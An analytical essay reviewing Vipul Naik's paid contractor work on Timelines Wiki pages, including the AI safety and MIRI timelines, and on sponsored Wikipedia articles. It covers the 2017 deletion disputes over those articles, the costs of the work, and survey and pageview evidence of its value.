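# Vipul Naik's paid contract work on timelines and Wikipedia pages

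## The timelines: what they contain and how they are kept up

Since 2015 Vipul Naik has paid contractors, chiefly Issa Rice and Sebastian Sanchez, to write timelines, Wikipedia articles and other reference material. He and the contractors use the word "timeline" for a reference page on one subject, such as an organisation, a disease or a field of research. Its main part is a table of dated events with footnotes, usually preceded by a short summary that splits the subject's history into periods. Timelines Wiki, which hosts the timelines, dates from March 2017 and is on Rice's web domain.

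Naik also wanted timelines on Wikipedia. In *Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, a call for contributors on the Effective Altruism Forum, he mentioned that Rice had just finished a Wikipedia timeline of global health and was starting one on deworming, and he offered to fund similar pages on malaria and cholera. He wrote that creating the kind of page he had in mind involved "a complex synthesis" and would save a later researcher several hours of searching.

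Unlike a narrative history, which picks events that serve an explanation and connects them, a timeline lets each row stand by itself and leaves most of the connecting to the reader. Some rows help by referring forward. For example, the AI safety timeline's row on the economist Robin Hanson starting his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 adds that posts there later supplied the first material for LessWrong, the discussion site where much writing on AI risk appears. An encyclopedia article is organized by theme and relies mainly on what others have already published, while a timeline writer can also draw on archived web pages, tax forms and mailing lists. A footnote in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* cites a personal communication from a former employee. A timeline also differs from a bare list of dates because it includes sources, sorts events by type and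 summarizes periods.

### The timeline of AI safety

Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, which covers the field concerned with reducing the risks from artificial intelligence, has more than 440 footnotes and opens with a table of five periods. According to the table, the subject appeared only in fiction before 1950, and scientists took it up between 1950 and 2000. The first organisations formed between 2000 and 2012 and had close ties to transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology. The field became mainstream and separated from transhumanism between 2013 and 2022, and ChatGPT has brought AI to the general public's attention since late 2022.

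That is an interpretation of the history, and the period table has no footnotes, so a reader who wants to check the summary may have to go to another page of the wiki. For example, the summary bases the parting from transhumanism partly on the fact that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and sold its "Singularity" brand. The dated table below has no row for either event. Both are in the MIRI timeline, which dates the sale of the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to December 2012 and the name change to January 2013.

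The next part of the page is a table of highlights with a paragraph for each year from 2013 to 2023. For example, the 2017 paragraph connects a rise in cryptocurrency prices with donations to MIRI, and lists grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. These paragraphs are the quickest place to start for a reader interested in a single year. However, only one of the eleven has a footnote, and 2024 and 2025 have no paragraph.

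The writers then give what they call a partial list of inclusion criteria:

- They have tried to give every AI safety organisation a row for its launch, with an approximate date where no exact one exists.
- They include most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the field, but may leave out small ones and may not have added recent ones yet.
- For the time before 2000 they aim to be as comprehensive as possible about important fiction and scientific speculation. From 2000 on they are more selective, and look for commentary that was notable or that changed the conversation in some community.

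The grant rows keep to this well at first. The years 2016 and 2017 together have twelve rows for Open Philanthropy grants, from $32,000 for the forecasting project AI Impacts to $30 million for OpenAI. From mid-January 2023 onwards, the table has no "Funding" rows from any funder. The writers' caveat about recent grants covers a lag of some months, but hardly one of more than two years. Twenty-nine citations share a single footnote, which links to a filtered list of Open Philanthropy's donations that the writers consulted in May 2020. The grant rows seem to have come from that list, and probably stopped because nobody went back to it.

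The main table has four columns: year, month and day, event type, and details. It starts with the Golem of Chełm, which the page dates to about 1630–1650, a story in which an obedient artificial servant grows enormous and crushes its maker. Twenty-three rows cover everything before 2000, including *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Most early rows are short. The "Publication" row for April 2000 reads in full: "Bill Joy's article 'Why The Future Doesn't Need Us' is published in Wired." It has no footnote, but the title and magazine are enough to find the article. An "Organization" row for 2005 reads: "The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is founded." Its footnote links to an Oxford Martin School page, gives a retrieval date of 25 July 2017 and quotes the sentence that supports the founding date, which preserves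 the evidence if the web page disappears.

Rows with claims about an event's importance are weaker. The entry for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) says it had a "tremendous impact" on the standing of AI safety and supports this with a quotation from an article by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell. That impact is plausible, but the quotation praises the clarity of the book's argument, which is not evidence of its influence.

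The page also has counts of mentions on Google Scholar. The count for "artificial intelligence safety" is 683 in 1980, long before a field of that name existed, so the search presumably matched the words separately. The MIRI timeline has a better series, from searches for the institute's name in quotation marks. Those counts never exceed seven a year up to 2012, jump to 29 in 2013, when the organisation took the name, and reach 138 in 2020.

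Rice wrote the first version of the AI safety timeline in 2017, and many footnotes still have retrieval dates from July of that year. A note at the foot of the page credits him with that version, Naik with a considerable later expansion and Sanchez with the graphs. Some secondary accounts wrongly name Naik as the page's creator, although he did most of the later updating. The wiki's revision history only partly shows who contributed what, because Rice prefers to work on his own computer and track changes with Git, a version-control program. His edits therefore reach the wiki in bulk, and the smaller steps are in separate commit histories.

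### Three timelines of organisations

The timeline of MIRI starts before the organisation did, with early writings by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and has about 260 footnotes to its rows. It also has what its writers call an experimental section of sample questions, meant for readers who arrive without a clear purpose. Readers can answer these from the table, even if nobody has written a history of the subject. One question is which Singularity Summits MIRI hosted and when. The reader sorts the table by type of event, looks at the rows marked "Conference" and finds seven summits, one a year from 2006 to 2012. Another is how the institute's explicit mission has changed. Sorting for "Mission" brings up four rows, most sourced to the institute's tax filings. In 2000 the aim was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and by 2013 it was to ensure that the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence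 has a positive impact.

The section then lists questions that its writers could not yet answer from the page, such as when some of the big donations took place. A long list near the end also shows what the page is missing. One note, dated 6 July 2017, lists the years with few events so far, including 2003 with one and 2008 with three. The page also includes unflattering material, such as the theft of $118,803 that MIRI reported for 2009 and the 2012 essay in which Holden Karnofsky explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

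Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, on a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, is a stub by comparison. It has eleven rows, from August 2016 to April 2018, and a single period, summarised in effect as the centre existing and producing research. The rows are careful. Rice, who wrote the first version, dates a change of logo to 4–12 April 2018, with footnotes citing archived copies of the centre's website from those two dates. The row on the Alignment Newsletter includes a remark that the announcement leaves unclear whether the centre officially produces the newsletter. The last row describes a workshop as planned for 28–29 April 2018, and nobody has updated it to record that the workshop happened.

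Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* is less thorough than it looks, because its inclusion criteria do not match its rows. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The timeline has fifty rows and seventeen inclusion criteria, each for a different type of event. One criterion covers video releases, and the period summary mentions the institute's 2017 film "Slaughterbots", but the table has no row for that film or any other video. Seven types of event in the table, including "Partnership" and "Public Outreach", have no criterion.

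The dates are a worse problem. A January 2019 conference and a March 2019 campaign against deepfakes each appear twice. *Life 3.0*, a book by the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, came out in 2017, but its row is dated 22 November 2020. The last row reports the launch of an index in December 2024 but cites a web page retrieved on 16 November 2024. Even the institute's best-known act, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, is dated 29 March here and 22 March in the AI safety timeline.

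The footnotes aren't much help in settling such points either. They consist of short titles such as "FLI White Papers", with no author or publication date. The source for the institute's founding is its Wikipedia article, and one of the two sources for its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico is Timelines Wiki's own page on AI safety. This timeline is best used as a set of leads to check elsewhere. It would be unfair to judge the other pages by it, since they are better, but their quality is not a reason to trust this one.

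| Timeline | Rows run from and to | Inclusion criteria | Sample questions | Note on authorship | List of gaps | Mention of funding information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | c. 1630 to May 2025 | Three | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI | September 1979 to June 2024 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, long | Yes |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 to April 2018 | None | No | Yes | Heading only | Yes |
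| Future of Life Institute | March 2014 to December 2024 | Seventeen | Yes | No | No | No |

### Where the coverage stops

The date of a timeline's last row is a poor guide to how far its thorough coverage extends. According to a notice at the top of the MIRI timeline, the page has "focused coverage" only until November 2021 and probably misses important later developments. Sixteen rows nonetheless cover January 2022 to June 2024, but they differ in quality from the older ones. MIRI's announcement of its Visible Thoughts Project, an attempt to build a dataset of stories annotated with the reasoning behind them, appears under both November 2021 and April 2022, and the April row is placed below one for June. Some of the newer rows also end in praise. One lists policy submissions and ends with the remark that "this proactive engagement highlights MIRI's strategic involvement". The summary of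 periods is also out of date. It lists Nate Soares as executive director "to the present", although a row for April 2023 records that he became president and Malo Bourgon became chief executive.

An earlier copy of the AI safety timeline had a similar notice, with November 2022 as the limit. The timeline's rows now run to 28 May 2025, about a year and a half behind as of December 2026. It has 28 rows for the period from 18 January 2023 to the end of that year, five for all of 2024, and eleven for the first five months of 2025. It has none between May 2024 and January 2025, though the field was active then. In September 2024, for example, the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a much-disputed bill on the safety of large AI models. The gap more probably reflects when someone had time to work on the page. Rows per year are therefore an unreliable measure of how active the field was, at least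 for the recent years.

An event is also more likely to get a row if people on LessWrong discussed it. Of those 28 rows for 2023, 17 mention LessWrong, often to report how many comments a post drew there or what the commenters thought. This fits the stated criterion of commentary that mattered in specific communities, and it is a strength in a history of the people who gather on LessWrong. But research on AI risk that appeared only in academic journals, or in languages other than English, would be easy to miss this way.

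In the AI safety timeline's list of missing content, one writer suggests adding work by the MIRI researcher Abram Demski but says, "I don't know enough to decide which things are most important". Other items on the list are out of date or unanswered. The launch of the research organisation Ought is still listed as missing, although the highlights for 2018 mention it and the criteria call for a row on every such launch. With so few regular contributors, such gaps can remain for years.

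Sharing text between pages saves labour, but it can also spread errors, since a mistake in one copy will usually be in the other. For example, the AI safety and MIRI timelines have nearly identical rows on Open Philanthropy's October 2017 grant to MIRI, including the explanation of the grantmaker's reasons.

### What a timeline costs

None of the four pages gives a price, though three include a note that funding information is available. The amounts are in the payment record, the public website where Naik lists each paid task with its worker, date, payer and amount. The cost of a timeline is the sum of the rows for its first version, any graphs and every later expansion. One page of the record, *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, has a small example, although the project is not a timeline. In March 2025 Rice spent five hours on a script for processing nutrition data and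 an hour and 48 minutes on entering data, both at $12 an hour. The two tasks cost $60.00 and $21.60, for a total of $81.60.

The timeline pages do not list hours, so the cost can only be estimated roughly. At the two hourly rates on that page of the record, $7.50 and $12, a hundred hours of a contractor's time would cost between $750 and $1,200. An estimate based on contractors' pay would understate the work that went into the AI safety timeline, because Naik did much of the expansion himself and the payment record covers only what he paid others. His unpaid time may well account for more of the total than the contractors' pay.

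### Subjects outside AI

AI is a small part of what the wiki covers. A working list for Sanchez on Timelines, with entries from 2018 and 2019, includes timelines of bicycle transportation, mobile telephony, WikiLeaks, the start-up investor Y Combinator, veganism, the Delhi metro, private health insurance, and food and nutrition in India, China, Japan and Belgium. Sanchez was to remove each finished timeline from the list once it appeared in the payment record.

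The list also shows how a draft became a finished page. A reviewer sometimes returned a timeline with comments, which Sanchez ticked off as he dealt with them. Some were requests for more context, such as the remark that the Y Combinator page recorded the investor Peter Thiel's arrival but not his departure. Others were about mistakes. For example, the WikiLeaks draft listed the Thai government blocking the site on two different dates in 2010. The reviewer asked whether this had happened twice, and Sanchez found that the November date was wrong. The FLI timeline still contains duplicates of this sort, which suggests that nobody checked it as closely.

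Some of the new subjects came from Sanchez, who proposed about forty, including skin cancer, stock exchanges, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the history of shopping. He asked Naik to put a cross against any that did not interest him, so Naik could turn down a proposal before work on it began.

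## The paid Wikipedia articles and the 2017 deletions

Naik's contractors wrote for Wikipedia before they wrote for Timelines Wiki. He began paying for Wikipedia articles in April 2015 and stopped in March 2017, after the payments caused a dispute with Wikipedia's volunteer editors. That month, an administrator deleted Wikipedia's GiveWell article and a group of timelines about social media companies, and other editors challenged the deletions.

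### What Naik paid for

The first paid writer was Alex K. Chen. Naik's *Sponsored Wikipedia editing* lists three pages that earned Chen one-off fees in 2015: a biography of the start-up founder Parker Conrad ($25), a timeline of the discussion site Reddit ($60) and a timeline of the ride-hailing company Uber ($35, down from $60 after missed deadlines). Chen also earned a small sum per thousand pageviews. Naik suggested many subjects, but Chen mostly picked others, and the pages were often too short to earn a fee. Naik had not approved the Conrad biography beforehand but thought it detailed enough to pay for.

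In his April 2016 call for writers, and in notes that he added to it over the following weeks, Naik described the work of three others:

- Rice wrote about global health and poverty, and had earlier worked on taxation and immigration. He also wrote a page on the Open Philanthropy Project, as the grantmaker was then called.
- Sanchez wrote timelines of malaria, cholera and research on ageing, and a page on healthcare in China.
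- Jesse Clifton wrote timelines of animal welfare and pages on animal welfare in particular countries.

Naik also paid for a page on The Humane League, an animal protection charity, and then expanded it himself. That summer a friend of Rice's recruited a group of high school students to write articles, but none of them continued into the autumn.

In the payment record, Naik lists $4,146 for Rice's work on Wikipedia, all of it from 2015 to 2017. A little over half was for new pages and most of the rest for updates to existing ones.

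| Rice's pay for | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia pages | $400 | $1,823 | $202 | $0 |
| Updates to Wikipedia pages | $20 | $960 | $701 | $0 |
| Other Wikipedia work | $0 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Work on Timelines Wiki | $0 | $0 | $1,895 | $1,144 |

These sums convert only roughly into a number of articles. At Chen's fees of $25 to $60 a page, the $2,425 that Rice earned for new pages would correspond to 40 to 97 articles. The true number may well be lower, because a page on tax or immigration law probably takes longer to write than a biography of a start-up founder. This estimate excludes the other writers' pages.

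Naik disclosed the payments on his own sites. His call for writers linked to lists of commissioned pages with the price of each, and the payment record was online by December 2016. Rice's page in that record includes his Wikipedia username and links to his user page and contributions, so readers can trace the payments to his edits. But someone who came across one of the articles on Wikipedia would have had no reason to look at the payment record.

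### The rules on paid editing

Wikipedia allows paid editing, but its conflict of interest guideline, as worded in 2024, requires paid editors to disclose their employer (whoever pays for the edits), their client (whoever the edits are for) and any other relevant affiliation. The requirement comes from the terms of use of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. Editors can make the disclosure on their user page, on the article's talk page or in their edit summaries. All three places are on Wikipedia, so Naik's lists on other sites could not replace the writers' own disclosures there.

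The guideline also strongly discourages paid editors from editing the affected articles directly. They should propose changes on the talk page and send new articles through "Articles for Creation", where a volunteer reviews the draft. Wikipedia's page on commercial editing lists three proposals for stricter rules from November 2013, including "No paid advocacy". The community rejected all three.

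In a comment on the call for writers, Rice explained that Naik had taught him the basics, such as drafting pages in his own user space and including enough citations, and that Naik reviewed each page before publication. This gave every page an experienced second reader, but that reader was also paying for the page. Articles for Creation is meant to provide a reviewer who has no part in the arrangement.

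Wikipedia's editors worry most about the kind of paid editing that the guideline calls "paid advocacy", which means using Wikipedia for public relations and marketing, so that an article reflects the client's interests. The client is usually the subject of the article. A timeline of Uber that Naik commissioned doesn't fit this description, since Uber wasn't paying and Naik, who was in effect both employer and client, had no evident commercial interest in how the company came across.

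The guideline allows some arrangements of this kind. One is the reward board, a Wikipedia page where people offer incentives for improving articles, usually to one of the encyclopedia's official quality grades. Naik's fees for specific pages were similar in that he paid for an article on a subject without asking for it to be favourable. But he decided for himself whether a page was good enough for the fee, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers decide whether an article has earned an official grade.

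A sponsor can also have a stake that isn't commercial. According to the guideline, any outside relationship, including a political one, can create a conflict of interest, and campaigners who think they are only "getting the word out" may look like propagandists to others. Naik told prospective writers that liberalising migration was one of his top interests and that he hoped the global health pages would help donors. Such motives mainly affect which articles exist. They could also affect the content, because a writer who knows the payer's views has some reason to please him, though there is little scope for that in a timeline of cholera.

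The articles on charities are harder to defend. In *GiveWell*, Naik describes his dealings with the charity evaluator, which made him an ombudsman in about August 2011, a position that had lapsed by August 2016. He also sent GiveWell questions and suggestions, and paid Rice to investigate its work. If he had paid for an article on GiveWell, editors would have had reason to check it closely because of this relationship, even though he had nothing to sell. The same is true to a lesser degree of a page on The Humane League paid for by someone who cares about animal suffering.

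So the program was clearly paid editing, but most of it was not paid advocacy. That answers only part of the objection, because the disclosure rule and the advice against direct editing apply to all paid editors, whatever the payer's purpose. *Conflict of interest management/Proposed decision* (2024), from a later Wikipedia Arbitration Committee case, repeats the requirement to disclose employer, client and affiliation, and makes no exception for well-meaning sponsors.

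### The GiveWell article

Wikipedia administrators are volunteers with additional technical powers, including the ability to delete pages. Most contested deletions follow an open discussion, but administrators can delete a page at once if it meets one of the criteria for speedy deletion. Criterion G11 covers "unambiguous advertising or promotion". Editors who think an administrator has misapplied a criterion can take the case to deletion review.

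In March 2017 the administrator JzG deleted the article on GiveWell under G11. An editor, Charles Stewart, requested a review on the evening of 9 March. In Wikipedia's deletion review log, *Deletion review/Log/2017 March* (2017), Stewart reported JzG's reasons: people with a conflict of interest had done a substantial amount of the editing, and some of the language read as puffery. JzG accepted that Wikipedia should have an article on GiveWell, but apparently thought it better to start again from scratch.

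There is a good case for that view. Volunteers who take over a text from editors with a conflict of interest have to look for omissions as well as errors. Under the guideline, anyone checking paid text should search for independent sources themselves and watch for detail that may have been added to bury something negative. Checking a long article this way may take more work than writing a short new one. Keeping the text also rewards the people who added it. Suspicion of such editors can last, too. In the 2024 case, arbitrator Cabayi wrote that a conflict of interest puts a question mark over an editor's judgement and that "the mark fades very slowly".

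Stewart argued that a flawed article was better than none, especially if a notice warned readers that it was slanted. Many other Wikipedia articles linked to this one, and editors on JzG's talk page thought that much of it was worth saving. Deletion also made the dispute harder to settle, because ordinary editors cannot read deleted pages. Stewart had to refer people to a copy in Google's cache.

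Two participants, Inlinetext and Doc James, voted to delete the article. Stewart objected that this was not an appropriate vote in a deletion review, where the issue was whether G11 had justified the deletion, and that anyone who wanted the article gone but did not think it met G11 should vote to list it for an ordinary deletion discussion. Stewart seems right about the procedure, and this mattered here because the administrator's complaint about who had edited the article does not by itself show that the text was advertising.

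On 14 March Stewart asked whether it was time to close the review, and it had closed by 18 March. The result probably went against the deletion, because the editor who opened the next review cited the GiveWell case to support the new request. Wikipedia now has an article on GiveWell.

### The timelines

The second dispute was about timelines of Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and LinkedIn, which JzG had also deleted as promotion. On 18 March an editor, Kingsindian, asked for a review of all six. According to Kingsindian's statement in the deletion review log, two other administrators, Anachronist and DGG, had already told JzG that the pages were not unambiguous promotion. JzG had declined to restore them and suggested a deletion review. Kingsindian did not object to an open discussion on deleting the timelines, but wrote that speedy deletion "is not meant as a tool to bypass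 consensus".

On 29 March, after that review had closed, an editor called Cunard opened another for timelines that the first request had left out. A second administrator, Premeditated Chaos, had deleted some of them. Cunard asked for the pages to be restored along with their talk pages and redirects, arguing that the first review had shown the speedy deletions to be controversial.

Any deletion becomes controversial once somebody complains, so if a complaint were enough to overturn a speedy deletion, hardly any would stand. The disagreement of two administrators is better evidence, because G11 requires promotion to be unambiguous, and that is hard to argue when experienced colleagues had looked at the same pages and disagreed.

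The current text of the timelines gives some idea of what the argument was about, although other editors may have changed it since. Instagram's begins with events that reflect well on the company: funding rounds, product launches and user milestones, such as passing one million registrations in December 2010. But the wording is plain, and the other timelines include events that don't promote the company. Pinterest's records that a magazine publisher declined to meet the founders when investors were looking for a buyer, and LinkedIn's lists the launch of a competitor, Viadeo. An editor could fairly object that the choice of events is too favourable, but that is a weak reason to delete the page without discussion when the missing events could be added.

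At least four of the six timelines are on Wikipedia today: Instagram, Pinterest, LinkedIn and Twitter (now under the company's new name, X). Parts of them look older than the dispute. The last period in the X timeline's summary starts in November 2014, and the LinkedIn timeline's summary ends with Microsoft's purchase of the company in 2016. Administrators therefore probably restored the deleted versions. The LinkedIn timeline now has banners criticising its sourcing, similar to what Stewart had proposed for the GiveWell article.

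### How the deletions relate to Naik's program

There is little evidence that Naik paid for all seven pages. He does not name any of them in his history of the program, and the editors who requested the reviews did not mention a sponsor. In the payment record, Naik lists $530 for Rice's work on GiveWell in 2016 and 2017, but that total covers every kind of task. His examples of this research concern GiveWell's executive pay, the growth of its staff and a board meeting in June 2016.

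The timelines look like the work of Naik's circle, but their format is not evidence of a payment. The Instagram timeline has the same four columns as the AI safety timeline, including one for the type of event. However, anyone could have copied that layout, and Naik also wrote Wikipedia pages himself without pay.

The conflict of interest noticeboard, where editors report suspected cases, provides better evidence of a connection. When Kingsindian requested the review of the six timelines, the noticeboard already had a section about "many similar articles". Naik refers readers to a discussion there, and to another on the administrators' incidents noticeboard, for the controversy that ended his program. The deletions and the objections to his payments were therefore very likely parts of one dispute, even if he had not paid for the pages that JzG deleted.

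### What changed afterwards

Naik writes that the experiment "came to an abrupt end" in March 2017 after it created controversy among Wikipedia's editors. He does not say in that account whether the critics were right. He adds that much of the sponsored content is still on Wikipedia and that he no longer pays for new content there. Consistent with this, Rice earned $903 for Wikipedia work in 2017 and nothing in any later year.

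Rice's total pay still rose, from $6,253 in 2016 to $9,679 in 2017, according to Naik's records. The 2017 total included $1,645 for a website that lists donations, $1,380 for a portal of demographic data, and $1,895 for Timelines Wiki. The last amount equals his pay for creating timelines that year ($1,695) plus $200 for "content migration", so the migration was probably to the new wiki. Some of the migrated content may have come from Wikipedia.

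Timelines Wiki started in the same month as the dispute, but the dispute may not have caused it. Naik says only that some of the sponsored editing "has moved to" the wiki, and Rice may already have been planning a separate site. Either way, Wikipedia's rules on paid editing didn't apply to work on the new wiki, and the writers lost the outside editors who might have corrected their pages.

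## What is known about the value of the work

Neither Naik nor Rice appears to have published a full comparison of the program's costs and benefits. The payment record shows the costs in detail. Their writing on the benefits is mostly about how much one Wikipedia pageview is worth.

"Value" can mean at least four things here, and each needs its own evidence:

- Readership. View counts for individual pages are a start, but one would also want to know how much of a page visitors read.
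- Use by other writers and researchers. Citations count, and so do decisions that somebody traces back to a page.
- Benefit to the contractors and to Naik. Their own accounts are relevant, and later work that drew on what they learned would be stronger evidence.
- What the payments added. This needs a comparison with similar subjects that Naik left to volunteers.

### Readership and its price

In the summer of 2014, Naik worked on Wikipedia Views, a site that tabulates monthly pageviews for groups of Wikipedia articles. Rice wrote the script behind the summary table on the front page of Timelines Wiki, which includes some pageview data. But neither gives a view count for any particular paid article or timeline in his published reflections, so the real cost per thousand views is unknown.

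In a comment on Rice's *Wikipedia usage survey results* (2016), the essayist gwern, a Wikipedia editor since 2004, mentioned two articles he had worked on, both about statistical methods in genetics, that drew 35 and 74 views a day. Suppose a page for which Naik paid $60, his fee for the Reddit timeline, drew 35 views a day. After a year it would have 12,775 views, at a cost of $4.70 per thousand. After ten years of steady traffic, the cost would be 47 cents per thousand, or 22 cents at 74 views a day. These figures exclude Naik's time reviewing the page, and the views would stop if an administrator deleted it.

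### The usage survey

In 2016 Naik and Rice ran three surveys to find out who reads Wikipedia and how. Rice wrote up the first results in July, and Naik published an expanded version in December under the same title, *Wikipedia usage survey results*.

The first survey had five questions and went to a general US audience through SurveyMonkey, to Naik's Facebook friends, to readers of the blog Slate Star Codex (whose audience overlaps with that of LessWrong) and to a mailing list on Wikipedia statistics, which produced only seven responses. The second went to another general US sample and to college-educated Americans aged 18 to 29. For the third, Naik and Rice asked about 500 Americans a single question through Google Surveys, which shows people a question before they can open an article or video. The responses cost $325 in all, and the payment record lists another $70 for Rice's work creating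 surveys that year.

| Wikipedia pages read per week | Respondents | Fewer than 1 | 1 to 10 | 11 to 25 | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General US audience (Google Surveys) | 501 | 47% | 35% | 12% | 6% |
| General US audience (SurveyMonkey, first survey) | 62 | 42% | 45% | 13% | 0% |
| College-educated Americans aged 18–29 | 50 | 32% | 64% | 2% | 2% |
| Naik's Facebook friends | 70 | 1% | 40% | 43% | 16% |
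| Slate Star Codex readers | 618 | 1% | 37% | 36% | 27% |

Sixty-three percent of the blog's readers explicitly looked for Wikipedia pages in search results, compared with 19% of the general SurveyMonkey audience.

Naik raised his estimate of the value of a single view, because a view was more likely than he had thought to come from someone able to act on the information. But he lowered his estimate of Wikipedia's reach. He wrote that if contractors improved 100 pages on healthy living and the pages then drew 10 million views, those views might come from a few hundred thousand heavy users rather than millions of people.

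One commenter objected that heavy users of Wikipedia are more likely to fill in a survey about Wikipedia. Naik guessed that the blog had a readership in the low thousands who followed its links closely, which would make the response rate 15% or more. He thought the bias would have to be very strong to explain the gap. It could explain the gap only if nobody who skipped the survey read 26 or more pages a week, which is an extreme assumption. The share of such readers in the blog's audience would then be about 4%, close to that of the general public. A real gap seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

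The evidence that heavy readers are influential is weaker. Only 4% of the young graduates read more than ten pages a week, compared with 18% of the Google sample, which is the opposite of what one would expect if heavy use went with social position, though fifty people are too few to settle the matter. Naik came to think that education, income and age predicted heavy use far less well than reading Slate Star Codex did, and he suggested that the real predictor was broad intellectual curiosity. Curious people may or may not have influence, and respondents were not asked what they did with what they read. Rice was more cautious in his July version, writing that he and Naik were "still far from understanding the value of Wikipedia pageviews".

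Another commenter asked whether Naik should have bought larger samples, since $325 was not much money. Naik replied that a proper study would cost over a thousand dollars and that he had little uncertainty left about the demographic differences. Larger samples would have helped little, because the main uncertainty is about what readers do with a page. The surveys also covered Wikipedia readers in general, and people who look up the history of cholera may be quite different from people who read a blog.

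### Why view counts mislead

A page view can be very brief. In the three larger groups of the first survey, 73% to 80% of respondents said they usually read a particular section of an article, and only 23% to 34% said they read the whole page (they could choose both). Rice pointed out that this mattered because Naik was mostly funding whole pages. It matters less for timelines, which people can use to look up a single date.

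The older data that Wikipedia Views relied on included visits by bots, the automated programs that crawl the web. In an unfinished draft from 2016, Naik and Rice put the bots' share at usually under 20% of traffic and almost always under 40%. The same data left out visits from mobile devices, so the two errors partly cancelled. The mobile share varied by subject. Between July 2015 and August 2016, it was 34% of views for articles on philanthropic foundations and 58% for musicians, so estimating total views from a desktop count would mean adding about half for the foundations and more than doubling the count for the musicians.

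Wikipedia's traffic has also been falling, which Naik first wrote about in March 2015 in *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)*. According to the draft, this concerned him as a funder and Rice as a writer because part of Wikipedia's appeal was that an article there got more views than the same text on a personal site, and a shrinking audience would weaken that appeal.

Naik had better data by the time of *Wikipedia pageviews still in decline* (2017). Desktop views of the English Wikipedia had fallen by more than 50% from their peak in 2012–2013. He attributed 10 to 40 percentage points of this drop to people switching to mobile devices and 5 to 20 to changes in how the statistics treated bots. Other causes accounted for up to 20 points, and he thought social media and changes in search engines were the most likely ones. Human views on all devices had fallen by about 20%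 since late 2013. But in a survey of 1,036 Americans for the same project, more people said their use of Wikipedia had increased since 2011 than said it had decreased, so people's impressions are a poor guide to the trend.

The decline has continued. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that monthly views of "Vital Articles", a list of core subjects, were 26% lower across eight languages than in 2016–2019. According to *Career articles on Wikipedia* (2026), articles about careers have lost a median of 28% of their views since before the COVID-19 pandemic, and views fell much faster in late 2025 and early 2026.

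In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human, mostly from Brazil, and improved its bot detection, according to the foundation's Marshall Miller, quoted in FlowingData (2025). The new count showed that human views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, a fall that the old count had partly hidden. Miller blamed generative AI, social media and especially search engines that answer questions directly, often with material from Wikipedia.

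If Miller is right, views can fall without the articles being used less. Someone can get a fact from an article Naik paid for through a search engine's answer, without loading the page. View counts would then understate an article's influence, even though they are higher than the number of people who read it.

### Use by other writers and researchers

The best-documented use of a timeline is by one of its authors. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, whose current version dates from 2021 or later, Rice describes answering a question about the history of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. He relied on a timeline of the centre that he had already written, plus some internet searches. The timeline saved him work, but someone who didn't know about it would have had to find it first.

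There is less evidence that other people have used the work. When Rice shared a version of the AI safety timeline whose highlights ended in 2020, he asked readers how useful it was. One reader joked that, with a similar timeline for near-term safety engineering, much of a paper in progress would have "just written itself". The reader's plan to use the timeline appears sincere, but the comment is not yet a citation. Another reader praised the effort and asked why the timeline started in 2013. The full timeline goes back to the seventeenth century, so this reader had probably seen only the highlights in Rice's post.

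The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, cites the timelines. But its pages on Naik and his contractors are machine-written, so a citation there may mean only that a language model found the timeline. These citations could be quite useful if people read the wiki, but they also pass on any errors in the timelines, and they are weaker evidence of the timelines' value than a researcher choosing to rely on one.

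Use of Wikipedia articles is harder to trace because people often don't credit them. One commenter on Naik's survey reported sitting through a number of academic presentations that obviously drew on Wikipedia articles without mentioning it, which the commenter said is easy to spot if you wrote the article. Gwern reported similar experiences with his own edits. These accounts make it plausible that some of the articles Naik paid for had an influence that doesn't appear in citation counts, though they can't show that any particular article did.

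### What the writers got out of it

Rice's main argument for timelines is that writing one helps the writer. In his portfolio, he calls it a way of doing "due diligence" on a topic. A writer can read about events in any order and still end up with a chronological table, so someone who starts out confused can build up a history piece by piece. He thinks many people dive into a subject without knowing the basic events and stay confused.

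This is a plausible account of how a timeline helps its author, and it doesn't depend on anyone else reading the page. But it is an awkward argument for paying other people to write timelines, since the contractor then gains most of the understanding. Naik would have gained some from reviewing drafts and much more from the expansions he wrote himself. Rice also thinks Sanchez wrote most of the timelines on the wiki, so Rice's own experience covers only a small part of the work.

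Related projects helped Rice in a more practical way. He started AI Watch, a directory of people and organisations in AI safety, partly because he was deciding whether to work in the field and wanted to know who was already in it. AI safety later became his main interest. He is less satisfied with the Cause Prioritization Wiki, a site for public research on which problems deserve attention. He started it as a college freshman with guidance from Naik, but contributors willing to do a lot of work were hard to find, and the wiki made less progress than he had hoped.

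### What would have existed anyway

Rice says he worked on global health to gain research experience, work with Naik and build up savings. He had always considered reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) more important, and he sometimes found the global health work demotivating, though he still enjoyed the research and writing. He would probably not have written the global health articles without pay. It is less clear whether he would have done the AI safety work unpaid, since he had his own reasons to collect that information.

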